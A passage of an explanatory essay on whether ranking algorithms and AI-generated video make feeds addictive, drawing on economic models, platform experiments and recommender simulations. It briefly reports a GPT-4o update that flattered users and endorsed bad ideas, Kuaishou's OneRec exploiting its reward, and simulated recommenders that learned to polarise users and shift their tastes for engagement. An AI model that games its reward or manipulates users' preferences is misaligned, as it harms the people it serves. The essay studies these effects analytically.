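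Ichihashi and Kim point out that attention is scarce whenever addictive features do little to change a person's total time online. The effect of competition therefore depends on where a feed's extra minutes come from. If TikTok mostly takes them from YouTube and Instagram, competition probably makes all three more addictive. But if they mostly come from sleep, work and friends, a monopolist would be just as tempted to make its feed addictive, and rivals might restrain each other.

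A company that makes its feed less addictive may keep all its users and still lose minutes to its rivals, because most people can keep several apps on the same phone. In the model, if people could join only one service, they would choose a harmless one, and competition would drive addictiveness to zero. Companies could still plausibly compete on being less addictive, since people do leave services they find too hard to stop using. According to *Sam Altman deleted TikTok because he could not stop scrolling* (Constantin, 2026), Altman, the head of OpenAI, said that year that he had deliberately got addicted to TikTok to learn how it worked, and that he deleted it after a three-hour session one Saturday.

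The case gets weaker still if making a service addictive costs money, for instance for engineers and computing. Once that cost is high enough, rivals always make their services more addictive than they would if they acted together, however much time viewers have. They would all earn more if they agreed on a cap, but none gains by stopping alone. However, some features make a service both more enjoyable and more absorbing. Those features involve no trade-off, and competition over them improves the service.

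Companies' restraint also depends on viewers anticipating that a feed could be addictive. Ichihashi and Kim say that their model suits people who are susceptible, know it, and may stay away for that reason. Many people who install a feed at thirteen do not fit that description. If they do not anticipate the effect, companies risk losing fewer of them by making the feed more addictive.

In the model, limits on use help, but they work better against a monopolist than against rival services. If a person's use is capped at the time they would spend on a harmless service, a monopolist has no reason to make its service addictive. With two or more rivals, a cap on total time never brings addictiveness down to zero, because the services still compete for shares of that time. The cap can still help, as the table shows: cutting the available time from 1.0 to 0.6 lowers the addictiveness of two rival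 services from 0.16 to 0.07 and raises the person's net benefit from 0.07 to 0.11. A suitable separate limit for each service would do better, since no company could then take time from its rivals.

People might not solve this for themselves because, in the model, one user's limit is too small to change how a company designs its product. Limiting her own use therefore doesn't get her a less addictive service, though everyone would gain if all users limited their use together. The model leaves out other reasons people may have to set limits, such as not trusting themselves later in the evening.

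Companies that charge a flat fee, regardless of time spent, have no incentive to make their services addictive. They set addictiveness to zero because they can charge more for a better service. But if a viewer's total time is fixed and she gives up nothing by spending it, she benefits more from free, addictive services than from paid, non-addictive ones. In the example with 0.6 units of time, her benefit would be 0.41 with the free services and 0.38 with the paid ones. If she drops one addictive service, she gains a lot from spending the extra time on the other, so each company has to offer her more to keep her. This result depends on counting the stronger pull of each minute as a real benefit, which critics of these services would dispute.

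As in the creators' game, competition here raises addictiveness only to a certain level. Each company makes its service more addictive until the viewer would be just as happy without it, and addictiveness can't rise further unless something else changes.

### From choosing a clip to changing it

Generated video might be that change, because it makes content cheaper to produce and lets software alter it. *AI Video Platforms Will Make TikTok Look Tame*, an essay in the newsletter The Algorithmic Bridge, quotes at length a post in which Andrej Karpathy, a former OpenAI researcher, makes this argument. He wrote that video platforms have until now had to rank a finite set of clips that people made at some expense. Creators slowly learn what viewers like, and algorithms learn which clip to show to whom. He called this combination "a very, very poor optimizer", though already good enough to addict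 people to TikTok.

Veo 3, Google's video generator, produces clips with a neural network, so engineers can calculate how a small change to any of the network's internal numbers would change a clip. If they combine this with a model that predicts how long someone will watch a clip, they can find which changes raise the predicted watch time, make them, and repeat. This is gradient descent, the procedure that trains most neural networks, applied to the content. Karpathy suggested that the target could be engagement, clicks on advertisements or even how much a viewer's pupils widen.

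In principle, optimising generated video could produce much stronger clips than ranking uploads can find. In the earlier selection example, raising the number of candidates from a thousand to a million improved the best one only from 3.24 to 4.86, because ranking depends on strong items turning up by chance. An optimiser can start from a good clip and keep improving it, and may reach one that would not have appeared in any realistic number of uploads.

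But the calculation relies on a model that predicts how the viewer will respond, since nobody can compute a gradient through an actual viewer. Engineers train that model on clips people have already watched. The more a generated clip differs from those, the less reliable the prediction becomes, and the optimiser may end up exploiting its errors. Something like this happened at Kuaishou, where OneRec started to exploit its poorly defined reward. To correct the errors, a company has to show the new clips to real people and observe what they do, which is much slower than computing a gradient.

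A simpler prediction, called "hyperslop", does not need gradients. A platform would use software to vary properties of its generated clips, such as colour, cuteness or pace, A/B test each variation, and keep whatever raises engagement. It could do this separately for each group of users and eventually for each person. YouTube's thumbnails are a precedent, since years of testing helped to spread staring, open-mouthed faces across the site.

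This is feasible for a large audience, but tuning clips to one person is harder. Suppose half of all viewings run to the end and a tweak raises this to 50.5%. By a standard rule of thumb, a test needs about 160,000 viewings of each version to detect the difference reliably. A person who watches three clips a minute for an hour a day would take almost five years to supply enough viewings for both. A tweak that raised the rate to 55% would need only 1,600 viewings of each version, or about 18 hours of watching in total. The platform could therefore find one person's large weaknesses within weeks, but it would have to rely on what similar people did to find small ones, as ranking models already do.

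The most alarming academic predictions about generated content come from Khraishi, Iglesias and colleagues (2025), in *Real-Time Hyper-Personalized Generative AI Should Be Regulated*, a position paper at NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference. They argue that real-time generation will let content adapt to a person within seconds, while she is watching it. Because companies want engagement, they say, this would create "digital heroin" and compulsive use on an unprecedented scale, with adolescents especially at risk. They want governments to regulate it much as they regulate addictive substances, particularly for minors, and they want machine learning researchers to draw up design guidelines before such systems spread.

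Their evidence comes from clinical observations of social media addiction and from neuroscience on dopamine, a brain chemical involved in reward. This evidence concerns media that people already use, so the claim about generated content is a forecast. The Algorithmic Bridge goes further and predicts that watching could rise from 3 hours a day to 12, with content 10 or 100 times as addictive as anything a person could think of. Twelve hours is roughly the free time of a young person without a job, and no measurement supports the multiples. Karpathy says more cautiously that today's feeds are "nowhere near what is possible in principle", which may well be true, but he does not estimate how far away the limit is.

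Cost is a further obstacle. Karpathy describes human-made video as expensive, but creators bear most of that expense, and one clip can serve millions of viewers. If a clip is generated for one person, the revenue from a single viewing has to cover its cost. If advertising brought in, say, 20 cents per hour of watching, a feed that showed three new clips a minute could spend only about a tenth of a cent on each without losing money. Generation will get cheaper, and a platform could also generate clips for large groups, but it would then lose some of the personal fit that makes the argument frightening.

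### Generators that already learn from clicks and approval

The clearest deployed case is in advertising. *Improving Generative Ad Text on Facebook using Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes a language model at Meta that suggests wording to advertisers. Meta's researchers trained a second model on the past performance of advertisements to predict which wording would get more clicks, then used reinforcement learning to train the first model to write text that scored well. In a ten-week A/B test with about 35,000 advertisers, the click-through rate was 6.7% higher than with a model trained only to imitate good advertisements.

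So training a generator on engagement can raise engagement, but this system writes short texts for a broad audience, and an advertiser decides whether to use them. Kuaishou's OneRec is closer to a feed, but it only selects from existing videos. Nobody has yet shown publicly that a video generator trained on watch time keeps people watching longer than the best human-made clips do, or that it keeps improving after the first gain. The claim that a feed of such videos would also cause more compulsive use is a further forecast.

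Chatbots show both drift and correction. In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the main model behind ChatGPT, after adding a training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The new version flattered people and endorsed bad ideas, and OpenAI began to withdraw it within days. The company later said the added signal had probably weakened the one that kept flattery in check. Its A/B tests had looked good, and it had released the update although some expert testers felt the model's behaviour was slightly off. The drift argument predicts these events, except for the reversal. But the flattery was blatant enough for users to mock it in public, and a slower change of the same kind might have drawn no complaints.

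### What happened to Sora and Vibes

Two large companies opened feeds of generated video in September 2025. OpenAI's Sora app let people make clips of themselves and their friends and watch other people's. OpenAI was trying to capture the attention, and perhaps the advertising money, that go to short videos elsewhere, according to Associated Press' *OpenAI pulls the plug on Sora* (2026). More than a million people downloaded Sora within a week and a half, a faster start than ChatGPT's, and for a time it was the most popular free app in Apple's store, according to MacRumors' *OpenAI Discontinuing Sora AI Video App* (2026).

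Downloads of the app fell from about 3.3 million in November to about 1.1 million in February, according to estimates from the research firm Appfigures in iAfrica's *OpenAI Shuts Down Sora Social App After Six Months*. The app took in an estimated $2.1 million from purchases over its lifetime. OpenAI announced the closure on 24 March 2026, and the product has been unavailable since 26 April, according to the notice on OpenAI's *Sora 2 is here* (2025).

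Downloads measure new users, so a fall in them doesn't directly show how many existing users stayed. Still, it would be surprising for OpenAI to close an app after six months if people could not stop using it. OpenAI gave no public reason. MacRumors cites a report that Altman told employees the closure would free resources for the company's next models, and The Information's *OpenAI's Plan To Revive Sora* describes the app as one of several "side projects" that used a lot of server capacity. The app's use of computing resources therefore seems to have mattered at least as much as its popularity.

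Sora is also a poor test of Karpathy's prediction, because users wrote the prompts and OpenAI said at launch that it wasn't optimising the feed for time spent. Some of the early appeal came from fake videos of celebrities, and MacRumors attributes part of the later decline to OpenAI's restrictions on them. The novelty of generated clips may also have worn off. Sora does show that generated video won't necessarily hold people's interest without further optimisation.

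In October 2026 OpenAI was discussing a use for its Sora video model that would bring the technology back without the feed. PYMNTS's *OpenAI’s Video Model Sora Could Get a Second Act* (2026) relays a report that a start-up co-founded by the film producer Jeffrey Katzenberg and Sora's former research lead, Bill Peebles, wants to use the model to build tools for filmmakers.

Meta's Vibes, a feed made up entirely of generated clips, began inside the company's Meta AI app. In February 2026 Meta was testing a separate Vibes app, with a first version in Brazil and Mexico. Meta said interest was growing but gave no usage numbers, according to Kumari (2026), in *Meta AI's Vibes video feed may soon get separate smartphone app*. Meta had also said that the amount of content people generated in the Meta AI app tripled in a year. According to Social Media Today's *Meta’s Testing a Standalone AI Video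 App*, people had no simple way to make such videos there until Vibes arrived, so a large rise was almost guaranteed. The figure also counts what people made, so it is weak evidence of how long anyone watched. It is therefore unclear whether Vibes has kept its viewers, though Meta's decision to test a separate app suggests that it saw some promise.

A start-up called Kaon AI comes closer to what the "digital heroin" paper describes. Its chief executive, Jay Dang, told PYMNTS that instead of recommending videos, it generates them on the spot, in a story world that responds to the user's choices. He argues that a recommender can't help a viewer whose ideal clip doesn't exist yet. That leaves open whether a generator can make that clip and how long a viewer would keep wanting more like it.

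## How viewers change through boredom, quitting and shifted tastes

People tire even of things they like. A viewer who loved her first twenty watch-repair videos may swipe past the two-hundredth, even though it is just as good. If this habituation is strong enough, it cancels whatever a feed gains from better ranking or more gripping videos.

A viewer can get bored with one kind of video without getting bored with the feed. Suppose a format loses 20% of its appeal each time she sees it and recovers if she goes a few days without it. Five videos in a row would leave the format with about a third of its original appeal. But a feed with fifty formats can show her each one only now and then, so none of them wears out. Novelty could overcome boredom in this way, as the psychiatrist Anna Lembke says it does. The example doesn't support the claim about ever stronger stimuli, because variety alone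 kept her watching. Habituation pushes a feed toward stronger material only when variety runs out.

The effect of personalised AI video can wear off too. In *Does Personalized Nudging Wear Off?*, He, Ding and colleagues (2026) used face-swapping software to make short exercise videos in which people saw their own face on a fitter body. In a four-week trial with 31 participants, those who watched the videos kept performing better than the control group, but their improvement slowed after two weeks. In interviews they described getting used to the videos, which is probably better evidence of habituation than the slowdown, since progress in exercise tends to slow anyway. The trial was small, and its videos varied far less than those in a feed.

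### Learning what to ignore

Viewers also learn from experience which items are worth their attention. Unlike habituation, this learning depends on how good the earlier items were. Google studied it in the advertisements beside its search results. In *Experiment design and modeling for long-term studies in ads*, Hohnhold, O'Brien and Tang (2015) describe users becoming less inclined to interact with advertisements ("ads blindness") or more inclined to do so ("ads sightedness").

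An ordinary A/B test can easily miss such learning. If Google shows one group more advertisements, clicks may rise at once because there are more of them to click on, while users slowly learn to ignore them. One way to separate the two effects is to show the groups different advertisements for some months and then show both the same ones. Any remaining difference in clicks comes from what users learned.

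Hohnhold and O'Brien (2015) report in *Focus on the Long-Term* that the quality of the advertisements people had already seen or clicked on made them less likely to click on later ones (blindness) or more likely to (sightedness). Quality means how relevant an advertisement was and how good the page it linked to was. Google responded by giving quality more weight in its advertising auction and halving the advertising on its mobile search pages.

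The same kind of learning would limit some of the tricks that feeds reward. If lurid thumbnails keep leading to dull videos, people may stop clicking on such thumbnails. But viewers could become more responsive to a feed whose videos reliably deliver what they promise. This learning therefore restrains clickbait more than it restrains videos that are gripping all the way through.

People also adjusted slowly in Facebook's year-long test of notifications. Those who got fewer notifications used Facebook less at first, but the company's data scientists kept the test running because they suspected that more satisfied users would eventually come back on their own. According to the company post quoted in *Analytics at Meta* (2023), use in this group gradually recovered and ended up higher.

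This counts against the idea that pushing viewers harder always works. It is less reassuring for anyone who wants people to spend less time on Facebook, because the gentler version was better at keeping them there. Where viewers adapt to pressure, a company that tests for long enough can find a less irritating design that takes up more of their time.

Instagram's engineers reduced notifications by changing what their model estimated. An earlier model predicted who would click on a notification, while the new one estimated how much difference sending it would make. Someone who opens Instagram every hour may click on many notifications but would have opened the app anyway, so even a perfect prediction of clicks would not have been enough to identify which notifications the engineers could leave out. Meta (2022) says the new approach substantially cut the number of notifications with no decline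 in engagement.

### When watching uses up the wish to watch

Saig and Rosenfeld (2023), in *Learning to Suggest Breaks*, turn this kind of adaptation into a mathematical model. Good recommendations bring a viewer back more often, but each visit uses up some of her interest, which recovers with time. The equations are the ones ecologists use for predators and prey, with visits as the predator and interest as the prey:

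change in visits = visits × (β × interest − α)

change in interest = interest × (γ × (1 − interest) − δ × visits)

Interest runs from 0 to 1. It recovers at a rate set by γ, and δ is how much of it each visit uses up. The strength of the recommendations is β, and α is the rate at which the habit fades without them.

If the recommendations are strong, visits climb while interest drains away. Some time later visits fall sharply, interest recovers, and the cycle starts again. A short A/B test could catch only the climb. The swings shrink over time, and visits settle at

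visits = (γ/δ) × (1 − α/β)

If β is below α, her visits fall to zero and she leaves. Otherwise, stronger recommendations increase her visits, but never beyond γ/δ, which depends on how fast her interest recovers and how fast use depletes it.

Her interest settles at α/β. If β is twice α, she keeps half her full interest. If β is eight times α, she visits 75% more often but keeps only an eighth of it. She resembles Miro, who kept watching without enjoying himself in the LessWrong story.

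Saig and Rosenfeld then let the app answer some visits by suggesting a break. When β is more than twice α, breaks bring her back more often in the long run, and the best share of visits to answer that way is 1 − 2α/β. Working through the formulas gives the following, with all rates as multiples of γ/δ:

| β/α | Visits without breaks | Best share of breaks | Visits with breaks | Visits at which she gets an item, with breaks |
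|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.50 | 0% | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 4 | 0.75 | 50% | 1.00 | 0.50 |
| 8 | 0.88 | 75% | 2.00 | 0.50 |

Breaks can raise her visits above the old ceiling, but not the number of items she watches. In the last row, she visits more than twice as often as she would without breaks but watches 43% fewer items. Saig and Rosenfeld regard this as a success because they count visits as engagement, but a company that earns money from each video might not.

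They tested the method on simulated users built from real film ratings, and it raised long-run engagement by 6% over recommending without breaks. A cruder rule, which suggested a break once use passed a set level, could reduce engagement if that level was slightly too low. The simulated users behaved much as the model assumes. The model fixes how quickly interest recovers. If a varied feed depletes interest more slowly than a repetitive one, a company could raise the ceiling by adding variety.

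### Who leaves and who stays

Some dissatisfied viewers quit the app, which gives a company a reason for restraint. The strength of that reason depends on how easily they come back. *Algorithmic Content Selection and the Impact of User Disengagement* (Calvano, Haghtalab and colleagues, 2024) models a company whose most profitable items may also annoy its users. In the paper, "friction" means the difficulty of winning back someone who has stopped.

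In a simplified example, a gripping but irritating clip earns 3 cents and leaves an 80% chance that the viewer will watch another. A more satisfying clip earns 2 cents and leaves a 90% chance. If viewers who leave never return, a company that shows only irritating clips earns 15 cents per viewer on average, while one that shows only satisfying clips earns 20. If stopping instead has no effect on whether viewers open the app next time, the irritating clips earn 2.4 cents per opportunity and the satisfying ones 1.8, so the company earns more by showing irritating clips.

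Calvano and colleagues show that overall use can rise with friction, because the company works harder to keep people satisfied. They suggest that apps that send push notifications may face less friction than websites without them. If so, quitting restrains phone apps less than one might hope, since many people who quit are easy to bring back.

Quitting can also make a feed look more addictive than it is. If 60 people watch for 30 minutes a day and 40 watch for 90, the average is 54 minutes. If a change to the feed then drives away half of the lighter users, the average among those who remain rises to 64 minutes, although nobody watches any longer and total viewing has fallen by a sixth. Krueger and colleagues build this effect into their simulated news feed, where users who dislike the top article become less likely to return. After a few hundred steps, usually only one type of user is left.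 A company can avoid the mistake by counting everyone it assigned to a test, including those who left.

### How a feed can change what people like

Viewers' tastes can also move toward what a feed shows them. A change in a viewer's tastes caused by what the feed shows her is called a preference shift. Whether such a shift improves a ranking system's performance depends on what its engineers train it to do.

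Suppose a viewer clicks on 50% of the cookery videos she sees and 40% of the political ones, but each political video she sees raises her chance of clicking on the next one by five percentage points, up to 90%. A system that always shows the video she is most likely to click on next will show her only cookery and get about 15 clicks from 30 videos. Showing her only politics would get about 24. A system trained to maximise total clicks over all 30 videos can learn to do this through trial and error on many viewers, without any concept of persuasion.

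A system trained only on the next click may still change a viewer's later tastes, even though its training doesn't reward it for doing so. If she likes cookery videos and watching them makes her like them more, the system will strengthen that taste just by showing her what she likes.

Training on immediate results also doesn't reliably prevent a system from learning to influence the future. Krueger and colleagues tested this with a game in which a learner plays against its own previous move, choosing each round to cooperate or defect. Defecting earns half a point more in the current round but loses a full point in the next, so a learner that considers only the current round should always defect. Simple learners almost always did, but many stopped when the researchers added the outer loop that copies the most successful learners.

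Some learners cooperated even without that loop. Q-learning, a standard method that estimates how much reward each action brings, cooperated 80–90% of the time in three of five runs, although the researchers had set it to ignore future rewards. A learner that cooperated in the last round usually cooperates again, so cooperation tends to coincide with good rounds, and the method credits it with their rewards. Something similar could happen in a feed. If a month of political videos has made a viewer keen on politics, the system credits the next political video with her click and may keep showing her more, even if it ignores future rewards.

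Krueger and colleagues tried to prevent this by moving learners between copies of the environment, so that none benefited from its own earlier influence. That worked in the game but not in the simulated news feed. There, the outer loop produced extra shifts only among systems with more than 60% accuracy, which fits the worry that better systems influence people more.

### Two simulations of deliberate influence

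Kasirzadeh and Evans (2023), in *User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems*, looked for a system that would change people's tastes to satisfy them later. Their simulated system recommends 30 articles to a user, each from a left-wing, centrist or right-wing source. A strongly left-wing user starts with a 40% chance of clicking on a left-wing article and a 10% chance for each of the other two kinds. When the system shows such users a right-wing article, they become more likely to click on left-wing ones, up to a limit of 75%.

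The researchers trained the system with Q-learning, this time rewarding it for clicks over the whole sequence. With a left-wing user, it spent most of the first quarter of the sequence identifying the user's tastes. It then showed mainly right-wing articles, although the user rarely clicked on them, and switched to left-wing articles for the second half, after the user had become more partisan. It did the reverse with right-wing users. With the centrist, whose tastes it couldn't change in this way, it recommended what the user already liked. The pattern also appeared with users who weren't part of its training.

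A cruder system, which recommended at random for the first third of the sequence and then stuck with whichever source had done best, earned similar rewards. Kasirzadeh and Evans find this worrying because their system kept learning to polarise people even when a less manipulative approach did about as well. But the result also suggests that a company that avoided polarising people might lose little engagement.

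Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022), in *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, tried to predict, before deployment, how a recommender would shift users' tastes, and to penalise those shifts. In their simulation, each user's taste is a point on a circle. Users choose less randomly at certain points, so a recommender can get more engagement by moving them there. Users also drift toward tastes that match the content they expect to see.

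The researchers compared a system that maximises engagement over time with one that accounts only for the user's next choice. They also tested the long-term system with a penalty for moving users' tastes away from their original tastes, or from what those tastes would have become under random recommendations. The table gives each system's engagement score and the score the same choices would get if users had kept their original tastes.

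| System | Engagement | Same choices by original tastes |
|---|---|---|
| Long-run engagement | 7.49 | −0.08 |
| Next choice only | 5.71 | 1.99 |
| Long-run engagement with penalty | 5.28 | 6.21 |

The long-run system got the most engagement, but from choices that would have been worth nothing to users judged by their original tastes. The system that considered only the next choice moved tastes in the same direction, but less far. The penalty kept the long-run system much closer to what people had originally liked, but lowered its engagement by 30%. Carroll and colleagues call this loss slight. Kuaishou's engineers report gains of half a per cent as progress, so a company would be unlikely to accept a 30% loss unless someone required it to.

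A penalty also needs a standard for which changes are acceptable. People acquire new interests, sometimes gladly, and a system that froze their tastes would serve them badly. The researchers acknowledge that random recommendations only roughly approximate how someone's tastes would develop without a recommender.

These results all come from simulations whose designers decided in advance that recommendations could change tastes, and how. The simulations show that ordinary training methods can produce systems that exploit this effect, but they can't show how large it is in real people.

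### Stronger tastes and more predictable ones

A viewer's tastes can shift without her coming to need stronger material. Suppose someone who started with a dozen interests watches almost nothing but politics after a year on a feed. The feed now rarely shows her anything she skips, so she watches for longer, but last year's political videos might hold her attention just as well as today's. Carroll and colleagues' simulated users changed in roughly this way, becoming easier to satisfy because their choices were less random. Watch time stops growing for this reason once the feed nearly always predicts correctly what a viewer will watch.

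A viewer who has watched so many dangerous stunts that ordinary ones bore him needs a more dangerous stunt to feel the same excitement, much as a drug user who has developed tolerance needs a larger dose. The argument that feeds will keep drifting toward stronger stimuli depends on viewers like him, because his demand for stronger material can keep growing after the feed has learned exactly what he likes.

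Even he may not spend more time on the feed. If the stunts become 10% more exciting and his response to them weakens to match, he watches for as long as before, so the content has escalated without strengthening the feed's hold on him. His viewing time grows only if the content becomes more exciting faster than he gets used to it, or if he responds to his growing boredom by watching more.

Google's and Facebook's experiments show that real users change over months, but they concern advertisements and notifications, and neither measured whether users came to want stronger videos. The polarisation rule in Kasirzadeh and Evans's simulation has some empirical support. They cite a 2018 study by the sociologist Christopher Bail and colleagues, which found that exposure to opposing views on social media can increase political polarisation. This is evidence that what people see on a platform can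 change their opinions, but it doesn't show that a feed trained for engagement makes them want increasingly extreme material.

Carroll and colleagues wrote in 2022 that the extent of undesirable influence on preferences in practice "has yet to be measured". Measuring it is difficult partly because platforms record what people choose, not their underlying tastes. Researchers can use automated accounts to test whether a feed offers more extreme videos to an account that keeps watching them, but not whether watching changes a person's tastes, because the accounts have none.

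The method for measuring advertisement blindness suggests a better test. Researchers could give one group an engagement-ranked feed and another a chronological feed for several months, then show both the same mix of mild and intense videos. If the ranked feed had dulled people's responses, that group would skip more of the mild videos, even those on their favourite subjects. If it had only narrowed their interests, they would skip other subjects but watch mild videos on their favourite ones as readily as before. This experiment would expose people to the harm it is meant to detect, an ethical problem that Kasirzadeh and Evans raise about testing manipulation on real users. Researchers could reduce that risk by recruiting volunteers who already use ranked feeds, moving them to a chronological feed and testing whether mild videos regain their appeal.

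## Whether more engagement means more addiction

A company that keeps its viewers from getting bored and leaving gets more of their time, which makes its feed "addictive" only in the weakest of the three senses. The argument's fifth premise must link that extra time to unwanted or problematic use. People may watch for longer because they like the videos more or because they find it harder to stop, and watch time alone doesn't distinguish between these reasons.

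### A viewer in two minds

In *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022) compare a platform to a party host whose guest has just emptied a bowl of crisps. The guest may love crisps, or may be hoping someone will take the bowl away. A well-meaning host who always refills the bowl can make things worse.

In their model, a viewer has an impulsive self and a reflective self. After each item, the impulsive self goes on to the next one with probability p, whatever the reflective self wants. Otherwise the reflective self decides. After each item, the reflective self still wants more with probability q. Items are worth v to it on average until it has had enough, and nothing after that. With every item, the viewer also gives up W, the value of whatever else she could be doing.

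On average she wants 1/(1 − q) items and then overstays by p/(1 − p). This gives

items watched = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p)

net benefit = (v − W)/(1 − q) − W × p/(1 − p)

where the benefit is the reflective self's. Kleinberg and colleagues call p the "moreishness" of the content.

Suppose q is 0.9, so she wants ten items, and v is 1.5 and W is 1. Those ten items give her a net gain of 5, and each further item reduces that gain by 1.

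| p | Unwanted items | Items watched | Net benefit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 10 | +5 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 11 | +4 |
| 5/6 | 5 | 15 | 0 |
| 0.9 | 9 | 19, if she came | −4 |

In the last row she doesn't open the app, because her reflective self, which makes that decision, foresees that she would stay too long. A company that kept making its videos more moreish would therefore see her sessions lengthen from 10 items to 15 and then drop to zero. Kleinberg and colleagues prove that, in general, when only moreishness changes, the level that gets the most engagement leaves the viewer with no net benefit. They connect the sudden drop with people, often the heaviest users, who announce that they are deleting their accounts.

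The risk of losing viewers restrains the company less in practice than it does in the table, because people differ in what else they could be doing and would not all leave at once. For someone with a W of 0.5, a feed with a p of 0.9 is still worth 5.5, so the company would lose its busy viewers but keep those with less else to do, who watch 19 items each. Viewers also have to foresee that the feed will leave them worse off before they can decide to stay away. If the viewer in the table believes that p is 0.8 when it is 0.9, she expects to come out 1 ahead, so she opens the app and ends up 4 behind.

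### Which way the content moves

The company could also have reached 15 items in a better way. Suppose it starts from the row where p is 0.5 and improves the feed so that her appetite lasts for 14 items instead of 10. She watches 15 items, as she did when p was 5/6, but she comes out 6 ahead instead of breaking even.

Some improvements don't change session length. If v rises from 1.5 to 2 while p stays at 0.5, her benefit rises from 4 to 9, but she still watches 11 items. The company might notice only that it can now exploit her more, since she would put up with ten unwanted items before leaving instead of five. In the creators' game of Immorlica and colleagues, quality similarly gave creators room for tricks.

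A change to the content will often alter several of these things at once. A funnier video, for example, may be both more enjoyable and harder to stop at. Suppose v rises with moreishness, so that v = 1.5 + 0.4 × p. As p goes from 0 to 0.5, she watches 11 items instead of 10 and her benefit rises from 5 to 6. Beyond that point, more engagement reduces her benefit, which reaches zero at 18.6 items. A company testing a series of such changes would see engagement rise each time, and could not tell from session lengths when the changes began to harm her.

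Kleinberg and colleagues also show that when the most engaging feed isn't the best one for the viewer, either it is more moreish or it keeps her interested for longer with items that are worth less to her. Their example of the second is a long series of instructional videos where one short video would have done. If p is 0 and she watches twenty items worth 1.2 each instead of ten worth 1.5, engagement doubles and her benefit falls from 5 to 4, although she never watches anything against her own wishes. Feeds can therefore waste people's time without being addictive, so a rise in engagement with a fall in satisfaction doesn't by itself show a loss of control.

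Even moreishness is not addiction in the usual sense. Kleinberg and colleagues point out that in models of addictive substances, past consumption can also change what a person wants later, whereas the viewer in their own model starts each session with preferences unaffected by earlier ones.

### How much use people would rather not have

In *Digital Addiction* (2021), Allcott, Gentzkow and Song measured both how much trouble people have stopping and how past use affects later use. In spring 2020 they recruited about 2,000 American adults through Facebook and Instagram advertisements that gave no hint of the research question. Participants installed an Android app that recorded their time on Facebook, Instagram, Twitter, Snapchat, YouTube and web browsers. At the start, their combined use averaged 153 minutes a day.

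A randomly chosen 60% of participants could use the app to set themselves daily time limits. A new limit took effect the next day, and most people could not override it immediately. Nobody paid them to set limits, but 78% set limits that restricted their use and kept them through the final weeks. Over 12 weeks, people with the tool spent 22 minutes a day less on the six apps than people without it, a drop of 16%. On average, they were willing to give up $4.20 to keep the tool for three weeks. People who were happy with their phone use would have little reason to pay for limits on it.

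The economists separately offered a quarter of participants $2.50 for each hour they cut from their daily use over three weeks. Use fell by 56 minutes a day, or 39%. In the three weeks after the payments stopped, this group still used the apps for 19 minutes a day less than the others, and over the next three weeks for 12 minutes less. The earlier reduction had weakened people's desire to use the apps, as one would expect of a habit.

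The study's best-known figure, that self-control problems cause 31% of social media use, combines the two results. In the first weeks the limits cut use by about 24 minutes a day. The economists treat that as the direct effect of removing temptation and then add the effect of a weaker habit. By their estimates, every minute of lasting reduction eventually removes about another half a minute through habit, so

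total reduction = 24 + 0.49 × total reduction

which comes to roughly 48 minutes a day, or 31% of 153. The experiment measured the first half of that figure, and the model supplies the second. One result fits the model badly: if habits weaken as people use less, the effect of the limits should have grown over the 12 weeks, and it shrank slightly. On the other hand, the calculation assumes that the limits removed temptation completely, and most of the alternative assumptions that the economists tried give a larger share. The 16% is the safer number, though it too comes from people who chose to join a study and whom the surveys walked through setting limits.

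Individuals differ widely from the average. *Digital addiction*, a Brookings policy brief by Allcott, Gentzkow and Song (2026), reports that self-control problems account for less than 10 minutes a day for 22% of participants and more than 100 minutes for 13%. About 42% did not want to change how long they spent on their phones.

Participants were also slightly naive about how much they would use the apps. People in the control group predicted their use for the next three weeks just after the survey had reminded them of their past use, and their predictions were still about 6 minutes a day too low. They repeated this mistake in successive surveys. The error is small, but it suggests that the viewer who foresees overstaying and therefore stays away is somewhat idealised.

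Cutting use lowered people's scores on a questionnaire about addictive behaviour, with items such as losing sleep or using the phone for longer than intended. This connects unwanted use with problematic use, but some of the items come close to asking people how much they use their phones, which weakens the connection. The payments also raised a measure of well-being by 0.09 standard deviations, mainly because people could concentrate better. Happiness, life satisfaction, anxiety and depression did not clearly change.

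### The last hour and the average hour

These results estimate how much of people's use was unwanted at one point in 2020, but the fifth premise is about the *extra* use that a more engaging feed produces, and the unwanted share of that extra use can be very different. In the first table, a viewer who watches 15 items did not want five of them. A third of her use is unwanted, which is close to the economists' estimate, but all of the growth from 10 items to 15 was unwanted. If the company had lengthened her sessions with better videos, the unwanted share would have fallen as engagement rose. An average unwanted share of a third could follow either kind of growth.

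People gave up 39% of their use for $2.50 an hour, so that time was worth less than that to them. If a better ranking mostly adds time of the same kind, viewers gain little from it. But people who would give up that time for a small payment wouldn't necessarily pay to avoid it.

The 2026 brief defines a feature as addictive if people choosing in advance would rather not have it, even though they use it in the moment, and as merely engaging if it makes them want to allow themselves more. A company could distinguish the two in an ordinary A/B test by offering time limits to both groups. If people with the more engaging version watched for longer but set tighter limits than the other group, the extra time would be unwanted, whereas looser limits would mean it was welcome. Allcott and colleagues call for more research on this distinction, which they think courts and legislators also need.

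The brief reanalyses the 2020 experiment, so its data predate most of the growth of short video, which the economists say may have changed the nature and amount of addictive use. TikTok was not among the six apps. The average participant was 34 and none was under 18, although results for those under 30 were similar.

The brief also cites a 2025 study by Bursztyn and colleagues that complicates the meaning of "unwanted". Users valued social media when they considered their own use in isolation, but the total value turned negative once the researchers counted the harm to people who weren't on it. A student who wishes that nobody in her class used Instagram may spend two hours a day there because everyone else does. Her use is unwanted in that sense, but she has not lost control, and she has no reason to set a limit that would cut her off from her friends. A better ranking model did not cause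 her problem, though it may make the app harder for the whole class to leave.

Users can also benefit greatly overall even when some of their use is unwanted. In one row of the first table, the viewer overstays by one item and is still 4 ahead. Allcott and colleagues estimate that self-control problems cost American users a total of about $20 billion a year. They cite estimates of users' gains from a single platform that range from $50 billion to more than $300 billion.

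### What Twitter's ranking chose

A feed can also show people items they would rather not see, however long they stay. Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2023), in *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*, studied this with 806 American Twitter users in February 2023. A browser extension collected the first ten tweets Twitter's ranking had picked for each person, and the researchers also fetched the ten newest tweets from accounts the person followed. Participants then went through all the tweets in random order and said whether they wanted to see tweets like each one.

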